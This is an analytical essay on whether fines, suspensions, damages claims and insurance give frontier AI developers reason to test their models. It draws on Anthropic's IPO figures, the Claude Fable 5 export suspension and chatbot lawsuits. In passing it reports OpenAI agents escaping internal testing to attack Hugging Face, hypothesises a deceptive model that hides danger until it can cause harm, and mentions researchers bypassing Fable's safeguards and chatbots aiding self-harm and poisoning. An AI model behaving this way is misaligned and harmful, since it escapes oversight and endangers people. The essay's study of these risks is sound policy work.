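The condition leaves out other reasons to test. Many executives obey the law without calculating the odds, and staff may resign if a company cuts corners. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The condition also assumes that a company either runs a test in full or skips it, whereas a company is more likely to shorten a test than to skip it. But the condition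 shows whether a fine gives a company any financial reason to resist pressure from competitors.

### The maximum fines

| Law or bill | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher |
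| FRONTIER Act (not passed), breach of the licensed-audit duty | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act (not passed), disobeying a suspension order | $10 million per violation per day |

Both states reduced their fines during negotiations. An earlier version of SB 53 allowed up to $10 million, and the RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Even a fine ten times California's would be small compared with the $59 million saving.

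A court might treat each false statement or each untested model as a separate violation of SB 53, but California would need to win the maximum fine for 59 violations to outweigh that saving.

Daily fines are a greater threat than a single fixed fine because they grow until the company complies, which gives it a reason to end a breach early. At $1 million a day, a company that refused to hire a licensed auditor would owe $59 million after about two months.

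The EU's €15 million figure matters only for companies with less than €500 million in annual turnover. A start-up with €10 million in turnover could in principle be fined more than a year's turnover, so the EU's maximum fine is proportionally heaviest for the smallest developers.

### How do the fines compare with revenue?

The audited accounts in Anthropic's US prospectus show revenue of $4.585 billion for 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). Revenue rose to $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). By the end of October, the company's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had reached $81 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026).

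This growth matters in Europe because the maximum fine depends on turnover in the preceding financial year. If the Commission uses the last financial year before its decision, as it does in competition cases, the most it could fine Anthropic in December 2026 is about $138 million. At October's rate, the company brings in that much in about 15 hours. If Anthropic keeps selling at that rate until the end of the year, the maximum will rise almost twelvefold in January, to about $1.6 billion.

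A hypothetical company with $65 billion in annual revenue, somewhat more than Anthropic is likely to report for 2026, would take in $1 million about every eight minutes. Its maximum EU fine would be $1.95 billion, or about 11 days' revenue.

The table shows how likely a fine must be to outweigh a given saving if the regulator imposes the maximum for one violation and the company has no other losses (*L* = 0).

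| Saving from neglect | $1 million (SB 53) | $138 million (EU, Anthropic's 2025 revenue) | $1.95 billion (EU, $65 billion turnover) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Never enough | 7% | 0.5% |
| $59 million | Never enough | 43% | 3% |
| $510 million | Never enough | Never enough | 26% |

The largest saving combines $10 million in avoided testing costs with an assumed $500 million in profit from beating a competitor to market. If the company kept 45% of revenue after paying for computing, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, it would need about $1.1 billion in extra sales, or six days' revenue, to make that profit. A successful flagship model could plausibly earn that by launching first, but a minor upgrade would earn much less.

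Europe's maximum fine is therefore large enough to make a very big company pay for testing, even if enforcement is unlikely, but it is much less likely to make the company give up a valuable lead. If the Commission imposed only a tenth of the maximum, the chance of being fined would have to be 30% for the company to give up the $59 million saving, and even a certain fine would not make it give up $510 million.

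A higher maximum fine would help deter racing. The AI Act already allows fines of up to 7% of turnover for banned uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring. If the same limit applied to frontier models, the maximum would be $4.55 billion, and any chance of paying it above about 11% would outweigh the $510 million saving.

None of these fines would threaten Anthropic's survival. Financial Express reports that the company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Its 2025 accounts included a $1.5 billion settlement in the *Bartz* copyright case. That was about a third of the year's revenue and almost 11 times the maximum EU fine on that revenue. Sales in the following six months were still 14 times higher than a year earlier. A company this well funded can treat a fine as a cost of releasing early, so a fine has to exceed the profit from early release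 to deter it.

### What does a fine change in a race?

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple mathematical model of competitive pressure in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

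A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a competitor wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* (*enmity*) is how much the team minds losing. When *e* is 1, losing is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, its competitor can overtake it by choosing a level slightly below *s* − *d*. The competitor's expected payoff is then about *s* − *d*, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) from staying behind, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The competitor gains nothing by overtaking if *s* is at most *d*/*e*, so the leader chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or full safety if *d*/*e* is above 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With a lead of 0.1 and the same enmity, the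 chance of disaster is 80%.

The original model has no regulator. Suppose we add one, so that a team that wins with less than full safety expects to lose a share *f* of the prize in fines. The competitor's payoff from overtaking falls to about (*s* − *d*)(1 − *f*), and the leader can raise its safety level to *d*(1 − *f*)/(*e* − *f*), up to a maximum of 1. In the first example, an expected fine of 10% of the prize raises safety from 0.40 to 0.45, and an expected fine of 37.5% raises it to 1.

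A fine lets the leader be more careful because it leaves the competitor with less to gain by cutting corners, so it has to apply to both. If only the leader faced it, the competitor would be as tempted to overtake as before, and the leader could not safely slow down. The EU's fines apply to foreign developers that sell in the EU, but a company could avoid them by not selling there.

The effect of a fine also depends on the size of the prize. If winning is worth $50 billion, a $1.95 billion fine that is certain to be imposed is only 3.9% of the prize and raises the leader's safety level from 0.40 to about 0.42. The $50 billion is an assumption, but a modest one for Anthropic, which investors valued at about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares in November, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026).

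Companies have more room to be careful than the model assumes, because real competition has no single finish line, several companies can make money at once, and a developer can do some testing without delaying its release. But the model also overstates their incentive to be careful, because it assumes that every team loses everything in a disaster. A real developer might bear only a small part of the harm from a biological attack.

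Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the pressure to race is real. In his commentary on the filing, thezvi reports that the company expects to lose to competitors unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. He also reads Anthropic as unwilling to slow development on its own. A company has reasons to stress competition to investors, but this reluctance is what the model would predict.

### What would it cost to lose the European market?

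A developer that is fined keeps any lead it gained by releasing early, but it can lose that lead if the model is removed from the market. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may first hold talks with the developer and make any promises from those talks binding.

Suppose the company with $65 billion in turnover makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, and a quarter of those come from the model in question. Withdrawing the model from the EU would cost it $62.5 million a week in sales, or about $28 million after computing costs. The net loss would exceed the $59 million saving after a little over two weeks, and $510 million after about 18 weeks.

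The true cost could be higher or lower. Some customers would switch to the company's older models, so it would keep part of the revenue. Others would move to a competitor and might never return. The Commission had not publicly used this power against a frontier developer by early December 2026, so companies can only guess how likely the Commission is to use it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

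The US government showed more clearly what losing access can do. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards and was available to the public (National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality.

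#### The legal basis

The order came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls sensitive exports. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it was an "is informed" notice, which the bureau uses to tell a specific company that it now needs a licence to export something. The notice cited section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which covers military intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia.

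The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its concern, but says the government had never before used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its powers.

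Members of Congress also questioned the order in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), asking the Commerce Department which laws it had relied on and whether it had consulted other agencies and given public notice. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

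The government based the order on an export rule, not a testing law, because Congress had given it no specific procedure for stopping the release of a dangerous model. SB 53 does not authorize suspending a model, and the FRONTIER Act, which would, had not yet reached Congress.

#### The cost

Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, after the models had been offline for 18 days. Anthropic's revenue was about $11.5 billion in the second quarter, or $127 million a day, judging by figures in The Business Times. Assuming the two models would have added 5% to sales, the suspension cost about $114 million in revenue, or $51 million after computing costs. At 10%, both amounts double. The 5% is a guess, because the models had been on sale for only three days.

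Even the lower estimate is about 50 times California's maximum fine. The loss was still small for Anthropic, which made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter.

The longer-term effect also seems to have been small. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) hardly changed its revenue forecast, since customers could still use Anthropic's other models. But it lowered its estimated chance of a stock-market listing before late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%, and its pessimistic estimate of the company's value from $750 billion to $627 billion. Most of that estimated damage disappeared when the government lifted the order. Anthropic then listed in November at about twice the value in the original pessimistic estimate. The listing doesn't prove the forecasters' fears were groundless, since the pessimistic estimate described an unlikely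 outcome.

The government could stop sales again. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists similar orders as a continuing risk that could seriously harm its reputation.

#### Did it reward good testing?

A penalty encourages testing only if a company that tests well is less likely to suffer it. Suppose a suspension costs $300 million, and its probability is 10% for a careless company and 8% for a careful one. Careful testing then saves the company $6 million in expected losses. If careful testing reduced the probability to zero, it would save $30 million. For the same reason, *F* and *L* in the deterrence condition should count only losses that testing would avoid.

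Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. The company later said the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way round them, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic argued that the method was narrow and revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, said that Anthropic had "refused to fix" the problem.

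Politics may have played a part too. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic and the Defense Department had already clashed over military use of Claude. The administration had also asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Fortune (2026) cited in July. Another developer could reasonably conclude that staying on good terms with the administration would protect it more than thorough testing.

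The suspension did lead Anthropic to add one safeguard. FutureSearch says that Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's account, blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. A threat to sales can evidently make a developer build a safeguard quickly. The threat would also encourage developers to test in advance if the government published the standard that a model has to meet. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts.

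### Can small fines work if companies have to disclose?

Supporters of small fines can argue that a fine only needs to be large enough to keep companies' disclosures honest. Once a company publishes its safety framework and test results, customers can leave, journalists can compare it with competitors, and staff can point to broken promises. A false statement may also help plaintiffs or shareholders in a much larger lawsuit. On this view, most of the deterrence comes from *L* and little from the $1 million fine.

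Because Anthropic is so large, even a small fall in its share price after publishing a bad test result could matter more to investors than any regulator's fine. A 1% fall in a $1.5 trillion valuation is $15 billion, nearly eight times the $1.95 billion fine.

Large fines could also backfire under SB 53, because companies write the promises they have to keep. If breaking one cost $1 billion, lawyers would advise companies to promise very little. A small fine makes specific promises less risky.

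The weakness of this case is that the people who read the disclosures are mostly not the people at risk. A customer who wants software written quickly may not care whether the model could help someone else make a virus. Some customers dislike safeguards. Anthropic says keeping Fable users' data for 30 days, which helps it find and stop attacks, carries "real costs for us with customers". Thezvi also lists the issue among possible reasons growth slowed in the third quarter.

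Investors may care more about safety, but they have limited power over Anthropic. According to the registration statement, a company that the founders control holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, so other shareholders can't outvote the founders on them. Those shareholders can sell, but a share price reflects growth as well as risk, and an impressive but poorly tested model might raise it.

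Disclosure could even intensify the race. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams that know more about each other's capabilities tend to take greater risks. System cards include capability scores along with safety results, so a company that learns it is narrowly behind may release sooner. This is a reason to be careful about which results become public, though regulators could still see all of them.

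Disclosure probably deters crude lies, especially when staff can expose them, but it gives a company much less reason to run an expensive test that its framework never promised. Higher fines would be more effective where a regulator can set minimum standards for testing, as the EU can and New York's new office may be able to. California would need to add such standards to SB 53 first, or companies could respond to higher fines by promising less.

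## Do damages claims make developers pay for testing?

A damages claim can cost a developer far more than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, and the claimant doesn't have to show that the developer broke a promise in its safety framework. But claims encourage testing only if developers expect to lose them.

Ketan Ramakrishnan says in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of American tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers so far. A claimant must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury.

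### When is it negligent to skip a test?

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A defendant should take a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. If the precaution only reduces the risk, *P* is the size of the reduction. This is the same comparison that shows whether society gains from a test, so a court that applied it perfectly would make the developer count the whole harm and not just its own share.

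Suppose a developer could run a human uplift trial for $2.3 million and thinks there is a 10% chance that its model gives novices real help in making a virus. If the model does, the chance of an attack causing $10 billion in harm is 2%, and a $55 million classifier would cut that to 1%. The developer would buy the classifier only after a bad result, so the expected cost of testing and acting on the result is $2.3 million plus 10% of $55 million, or $7.8 million. Expected harm falls by 10% × 1% × $10 billion, or $10 million. Because that is more than the expected cost, skipping the trial would be negligent under the formula.

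Buying the classifier without testing would cost $55 million for the same $10 million benefit, so the formula wouldn't require it. The trial is worth paying for because it shows when the developer needs the classifier.

If an attack were half as likely, the benefit would fall to $5 million and the developer could reasonably skip the trial. Nobody knows these probabilities well enough to tell the two cases apart. Jurors don't usually work through the formula. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. They will probably look for something concrete to compare the developer with.

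### What can a claimant use as evidence?

A court may compare a developer's testing with that of other developers. If three competitors ran human trials on similar models, a company that used only a question set would have to explain why. But following the rest of the industry isn't a complete defence. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, even though few tugs had them, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

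A safety law can also help the claimant. In many states, breaking a law meant to prevent a particular kind of harm can establish negligence or create a presumption of it. Courts haven't decided whether SB 53 is such a law, but a claimant could still tell the jury that the developer had promised a four-week trial and stopped after three. If this raised the claimant's chance of winning $500 million from 30% to 50%, the developer's expected loss would rise by $100 million, 100 times the maximum fine. This assumes the harm has already happened and the claimant can link it to the model.

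Claimants have begun to cite developers' own documents against them. Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, died after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a 25-day plan for coming off her medication. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, her parents' complaint cites the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave. Users can't override the Spec's rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance on medical advice is weaker. The parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the safeguard their daughter needed. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model she used.

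In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o to one week to launch a day before Google. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for users' mental health, and that the model had passed. If the case goes to trial, a jury may have to decide whether the tests were good enough, but SB 53 gives a court little basis for deciding that.

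### Could liability discourage testing?

A test result can also hurt the company that paid for it. If the result is alarming and the company releases the model anyway, a claimant can use the record to prove that the company knew of the danger. The court may then award punitive damages, which punish the defendant, on top of compensation for the victim. Ramakrishnan thinks this gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose risks, as happened with makers of toxic substances.

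Another of his examples concerns how a model is released. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can log what users do with it, and those logs may later show that the model helped an attacker. If the developer instead publishes the model for anyone to download, victims will find it harder to prove which model the attacker used. Publishing can therefore carry less legal risk for the developer, even though it is the more dangerous way to release the model.

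The worry is strongest for a company that intends to release its model whatever the test shows. A company willing to add safeguards gains more from testing, because it can show that it found and fixed the problem. Not knowing about a danger is also a poor defence if a careful developer would have run the test. Still, a lawyer's advice not to write things down may be sound.

A legal duty to test largely removes this choice. A signatory of the EU's code has to assess biological risk and record the results, so the prospect of a lawsuit can then push it to act on what it finds. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could also allow extra damages against a developer that failed to investigate a harm or hire independent evaluators. Directors who neglected to hire such evaluators could be personally liable after a catastrophe. He doubts that these changes would be enough without regulation.

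### How do negligence, product liability and strict liability differ?

Under all three rules, the claimant has to prove an injury and its cause. The rules differ in what else the claimant must prove, and so in how much a good test record helps the developer.

| Rule | What else the claimant must prove | Value of good test records in court |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care | High |
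| Product liability | The model is a product and was defective | Moderate; they may show that the design was reasonable, but not that it met users' expectations |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The activity was abnormally dangerous | Low, except against punitive damages |

American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old. The AI-LEAD Act, a federal bill introduced that year, would create a right to sue AI developers under product-liability principles.

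Even if models are products, product liability would leave gaps. Ramakrishnan points out that it generally applies to products a company has sold or distributed commercially. It would be a poor fit for a stolen model, or for one that escaped during internal testing, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. Negligence law could cover both cases.

Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm its model caused, however careful the developer had been. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which are already subject to strict liability. He argues that a developer escapes liability for negligence if no known precaution would have prevented the harm, whereas strict liability would make it consider whether to build or release the model at all.

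Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be negligent if the remaining risk is too high, just as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. He found no case in which a developer had argued in its defence that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. California's AB 316 also prevents defendants from using the AI's autonomy as a defence.

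Ramakrishnan has two further objections to strict liability. Courts usually apply it to people who use dangerous things rather than to companies that sell them, such as gun makers. It could also make developers withhold useful abilities. A model that finds software flaws helps both defenders and criminals, but the developer would pay for the crimes and earn only a small part of what defenders gain. Weil proposes subsidising the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan thinks the subsidy would have to be implausibly precise, because a general one would leave the developer with the same reason to withhold the risky ability.

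On balance, a negligence rule rewards testing more, because a developer can use its test records in its defence. But strict liability gives the developer a stronger reason to look for precautions that a jury would not think of. This matters most when the developer knows far more about its model than outsiders do.

### Europe's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, a question that American courts have left open. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim without proving fault when a defect causes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage or loss of personal data. The old directive let member states cap a producer's total liability for identical defective items, but the new one does not.

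A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Claimants may argue that the AI Act's testing duties count as such requirements, but no court has decided whether they do.

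The directive also keeps a developer liable for all of the damage when a defect in its model and a third party's act, such as a crime, cause it together. The claimant still has to prove the defect, though, and a model that helps an expert with ordinary chemistry may not be defective.

A developer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. The developer's own ignorance is not enough, so it gains nothing under this defence by skipping a test that others knew how to run.

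Businesses can't claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover property used only for professional purposes. If a model helped someone shut down a hospital's computers, an injured patient might have a claim, but the hospital would need another legal basis. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made some fault-based claims easier by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume a causal link in certain cases. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. These fault-based claims now depend on each country's law.

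### Which tests do the chatbot lawsuits reward?

Most American claims so far concern harm to individual users.

| Case | Alleged harm | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Suicide of a teenager | Settled in January 2026, along with four related cases |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Suicide of a teenager | Pending in California |
| *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | A man with delusions killed his mother and himself | Pending in California |
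| Florida State University suits | Mass shooting that killed two people | OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the amended claims |
| *Gates v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT helped a woman plan to poison her husband | Filed in California in October |
| Nine state attorneys general | Misleading safety claims, harm to children and other complaints | Florida sued in June, eight others in October |

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that California courts have coordinated many of the private cases against OpenAI. Apparently, none of the pending cases in the table had reached a verdict. A settlement can cost a developer a lot, but it doesn't establish what standard of care other developers must meet.

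These cases mainly give developers a reason to test how a model behaves in long, emotional conversations. A developer that fears a suit like *Raine* will check whether the model detects suicidal thoughts, encourages delusions or lets a child pass as an adult. Testing the model on virology questions would not help it avoid such a suit. The state suits do accuse OpenAI of releasing models with insufficient safety testing, and Iowa's includes a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which comes closest to the risk of losing control of a model.

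The Florida shooting and *Gates* are more relevant to weapons, because the alleged victims were not the users. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports a claim over the shooting that ChatGPT either failed to "connect the dots" in the suspect's messages or lacked a design that could recognise the threat. Liability on that basis would give developers a reason to test whether monitoring can spot a dangerous plan spread over many messages.

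OpenAI argues that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). It also says that it could not have known what the FSU shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the company repeated its request for dismissal on 25 November, after the claimants amended their complaints. If the argument about factual information succeeds, a developer whose model explained a published laboratory method to a terrorist could make it too. If it fails, developers will have a much stronger reason to test for misuse.

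### Why are damages a poor deterrent to catastrophe?

A developer can't pay more in damages than it has. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that has $5 billion in assets, might cause $200 billion in damage and can choose among three levels of safety. For each level, the table adds the cost of safety to the expected harm, first for society and then for a developer that is strictly liable but can lose only its $5 billion.

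| Safety level | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total for society | Total for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The developer does best with the basic level, even though the comprehensive level is best for society. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule would help because extra care could free the developer from liability altogether. The figures partly support him. If a court accepted the advanced level as reasonable, the developer would choose it, paying $50 million and facing no liability. If the court required the comprehensive level, the developer would still do better to spend $10 million and accept a 1% chance of bankruptcy.

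The largest developers have more to lose. A judgment that bankrupted Anthropic would wipe out shares that investors valued at about $1.5 trillion in November, so Anthropic has good reason to prevent a $200 billion disaster. But Weil, writing in Noema, considers a system that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, the harm would be $10 trillion. Once the damages are enough to bankrupt a developer, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster gets. Insurance would hardly help the victims either, since Munich Re's cover for AI errors stops at $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

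Causation is a second problem, because an attacker might have succeeded without the model. In toxic-substance cases, many American courts use a doubling of risk as the threshold for finding that the substance probably caused a given illness. The same logic would make uplift trials important evidence. If the 1.4-fold increase that Hong and colleagues estimated for novices' laboratory tasks also applied to attacks, the model would account for only 29% of successful attacks, and a claimant with no other evidence would lose. At the top of their range, 2.62-fold, the model would account for 62%, and the claimant could win.

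A claimant suing over a missing test must also show that the test would have changed something, for example by delaying the release. Ramakrishnan expects judges to be flexible. In asbestos cases, they relaxed the normal rules of proof when those rules would have defeated a whole class of deserving claimants, and courts are often more lenient about causation when there is strong evidence of carelessness. A developer's own framework could also help the claimant, because a company that names biological attack as a risk would struggle to argue that one was unforeseeable.

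Suppose claimants have a 20% chance of winning after a $10 trillion disaster, and the developer can lose at most $1.5 trillion. The developer then expects to bear 3% of the harm. A precaution that lowers the probability of the disaster by 1 in 10,000 is worth $1 billion to society but only $30 million to the developer. That is less than half of the $62 million high-case budget for testing and security on a single release.

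Finally, damages depend on an injury. A developer that skips a test owes nothing if, by luck, no injury follows, and if it's lucky several times it may conclude that the test was a waste of money. Some public authorities can act before an injury, as California did over Hugging Face, but ordinary claimants generally have to wait for one.

### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts make developers pay for catastrophic risk while those developers still have the money. He would combine strict liability with punitive damages after smaller accidents. If an accident showed that a developer had also risked a much larger disaster, the award would include a share of that disaster's expected cost.

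Suppose a release carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, so the expected harm is $1 billion. It also carries a 10% chance of a near miss, such as a failed attack that does $10 million in damage. If the developer has to pay $10 billion in punitive damages after a near miss, its expected punishment is also $1 billion. This gives it the right incentive to prevent the disaster, even though nobody could collect $10 trillion afterwards. According to Harvard College (2026), by February 2026 Weil's framework also included compulsory insurance that would grow with a model's dangerous capabilities.

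The scheme works only if smaller accidents with similar causes tend to come before disasters. Weil concedes that it would not sufficiently deter disasters that are unlikely to produce near misses. A deceptive model that behaved safely until it could do great damage might never cause a near miss.

Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger risk, for example by blocking clumsy novices while doing little about skilled attackers. Weil acknowledges this problem in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would give heavy weight to how much preventing the smaller harm also reduces the catastrophic risk. This is sensible in theory, but a court would have to estimate both that reduction and the chance of a disaster that never happened.

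American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. In the example, they are 1,000 times the compensation. Courts can take some account of harm that nearly happened, but Weil's awards would go much further.

Weil also disagrees with his critics about whether liability or regulation should take priority. Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have described tort law as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability addresses the central problem directly. His case is better for risks that only the developer understands, since a regulator can't require a precaution it doesn't know about. But regulation has a clear advantage for the largest disasters because it can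 require a test before anyone is hurt.

### Should meeting a standard protect a developer?

Some legislators have proposed limiting claims against developers that meet a safety or disclosure standard. The RISE Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, would protect developers from certain claims when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish specified information about their models. An early version of California's SB 813 went further. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it would have given developers a defence against certain civil claims if an approved private body had certified their systems.

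The case for a shield is that it would give developers a clear reason to pay for an outside assessment. A careful company can still lose a negligence case, because a jury that has just seen a terrible injury may think a reasonable developer would have done more. If certification removed a 10% chance of losing $500 million, it would be worth $50 million on average, far more than the $2 million an audit costs in the high-case budget. A small developer might also find it easier to raise money if investors knew what standard it had to meet.

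The argument against a complete shield is that it would remove the reason to do anything beyond the standard. Suppose a certified developer discovers a new danger that the certifier's tests don't cover. Fixing it would cost $5 million but, if the shield still applies, would save the developer nothing in damages. Developers would also look for lenient certifiers, and certifiers that depend on their fees would have a reason to oblige. Victims would bear the loss when a certifier made a mistake.

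The enacted SB 813 kept only a weak form of the idea. Under its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit performed under one of its standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a developer liable. The developer can show the jury its audit, and the claimant can argue that the auditor missed something or that the standard was too low.

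This is a better deal than the original. If an audit lowered a developer's chance of losing a $500 million case from 50% to 40%, it would still be worth $50 million to the developer once someone had sued. The developer would also keep a reason to fix dangers the auditor missed. But the state has until 1 January 2028 to write its criteria for choosing verification organisations, so this benefit may take time to arrive.

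## What do insurers demand, and what do they refuse to cover?

A developer that fears a $500 million judgment can pay an insurer to take on part of the risk, which gives the insurer a reason to care how well the developer tests. Boiler insurers inspected boilers for the same reason. This arrangement has barely begun for frontier AI, because the policies on sale are small and insurers' checks mostly concern everyday errors.

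### How insurance can buy safety

Besides setting a price or excluding a risk, an insurer can test a customer before selling it a policy and refuse to pay a customer that broke the policy's conditions.

Cyber insurers have used most of these methods. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that they once relied on long annual questionnaires but now scan customers' systems continuously and generally require certain controls, such as multi-factor authentication. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI site, recommends that AI insurers similarly require adversarial testing and incident planning for full cover, and offer lower premiums to customers that do them well.

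The smaller the policy, the less safety work a premium discount can pay for. Suppose a policy pays up to $50 million and the insurer estimates a 4% chance each year of paying in full. Its expected claims are $2 million a year. If better testing and safeguards halve that chance, the insurer can cut the premium by about $1 million. Even removing the risk entirely would save the developer only a little over $2 million a year, so the discount on a policy of this size could not justify the $62 million high-case budget for testing and security.

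A condition can influence a customer more than a discount because a customer that fails to meet it may lose all its cover. David Sacks has suggested that insurers could use such conditions to give the voluntary White House accord some force, Hindustan Times reports. If staff reported a safety problem internally under the accord, an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover executives' personal liability for it. Executives would then have a reason to fix problems quickly, but also to discourage staff from writing them down.

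Frontier developers buy some specialist cover. Hindustan Times reports that insurers sell it to the biggest AI companies partly as reassurance for regulators and investors, and that insurers often base AI policies on simulations of how likely a system is to make errors. So some developers may well have their systems tested before they get cover. But no insurer appears to have published terms under which a frontier developer pays less for doing well in a dangerous-capability test. The clearer examples of insurers' tests and conditions involve companies that build products with AI or use it in their work.

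### What do the new exclusions remove?

Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional AI exclusions for commercial general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures other people or damages their property.

| Form | Claims it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
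|---|---|
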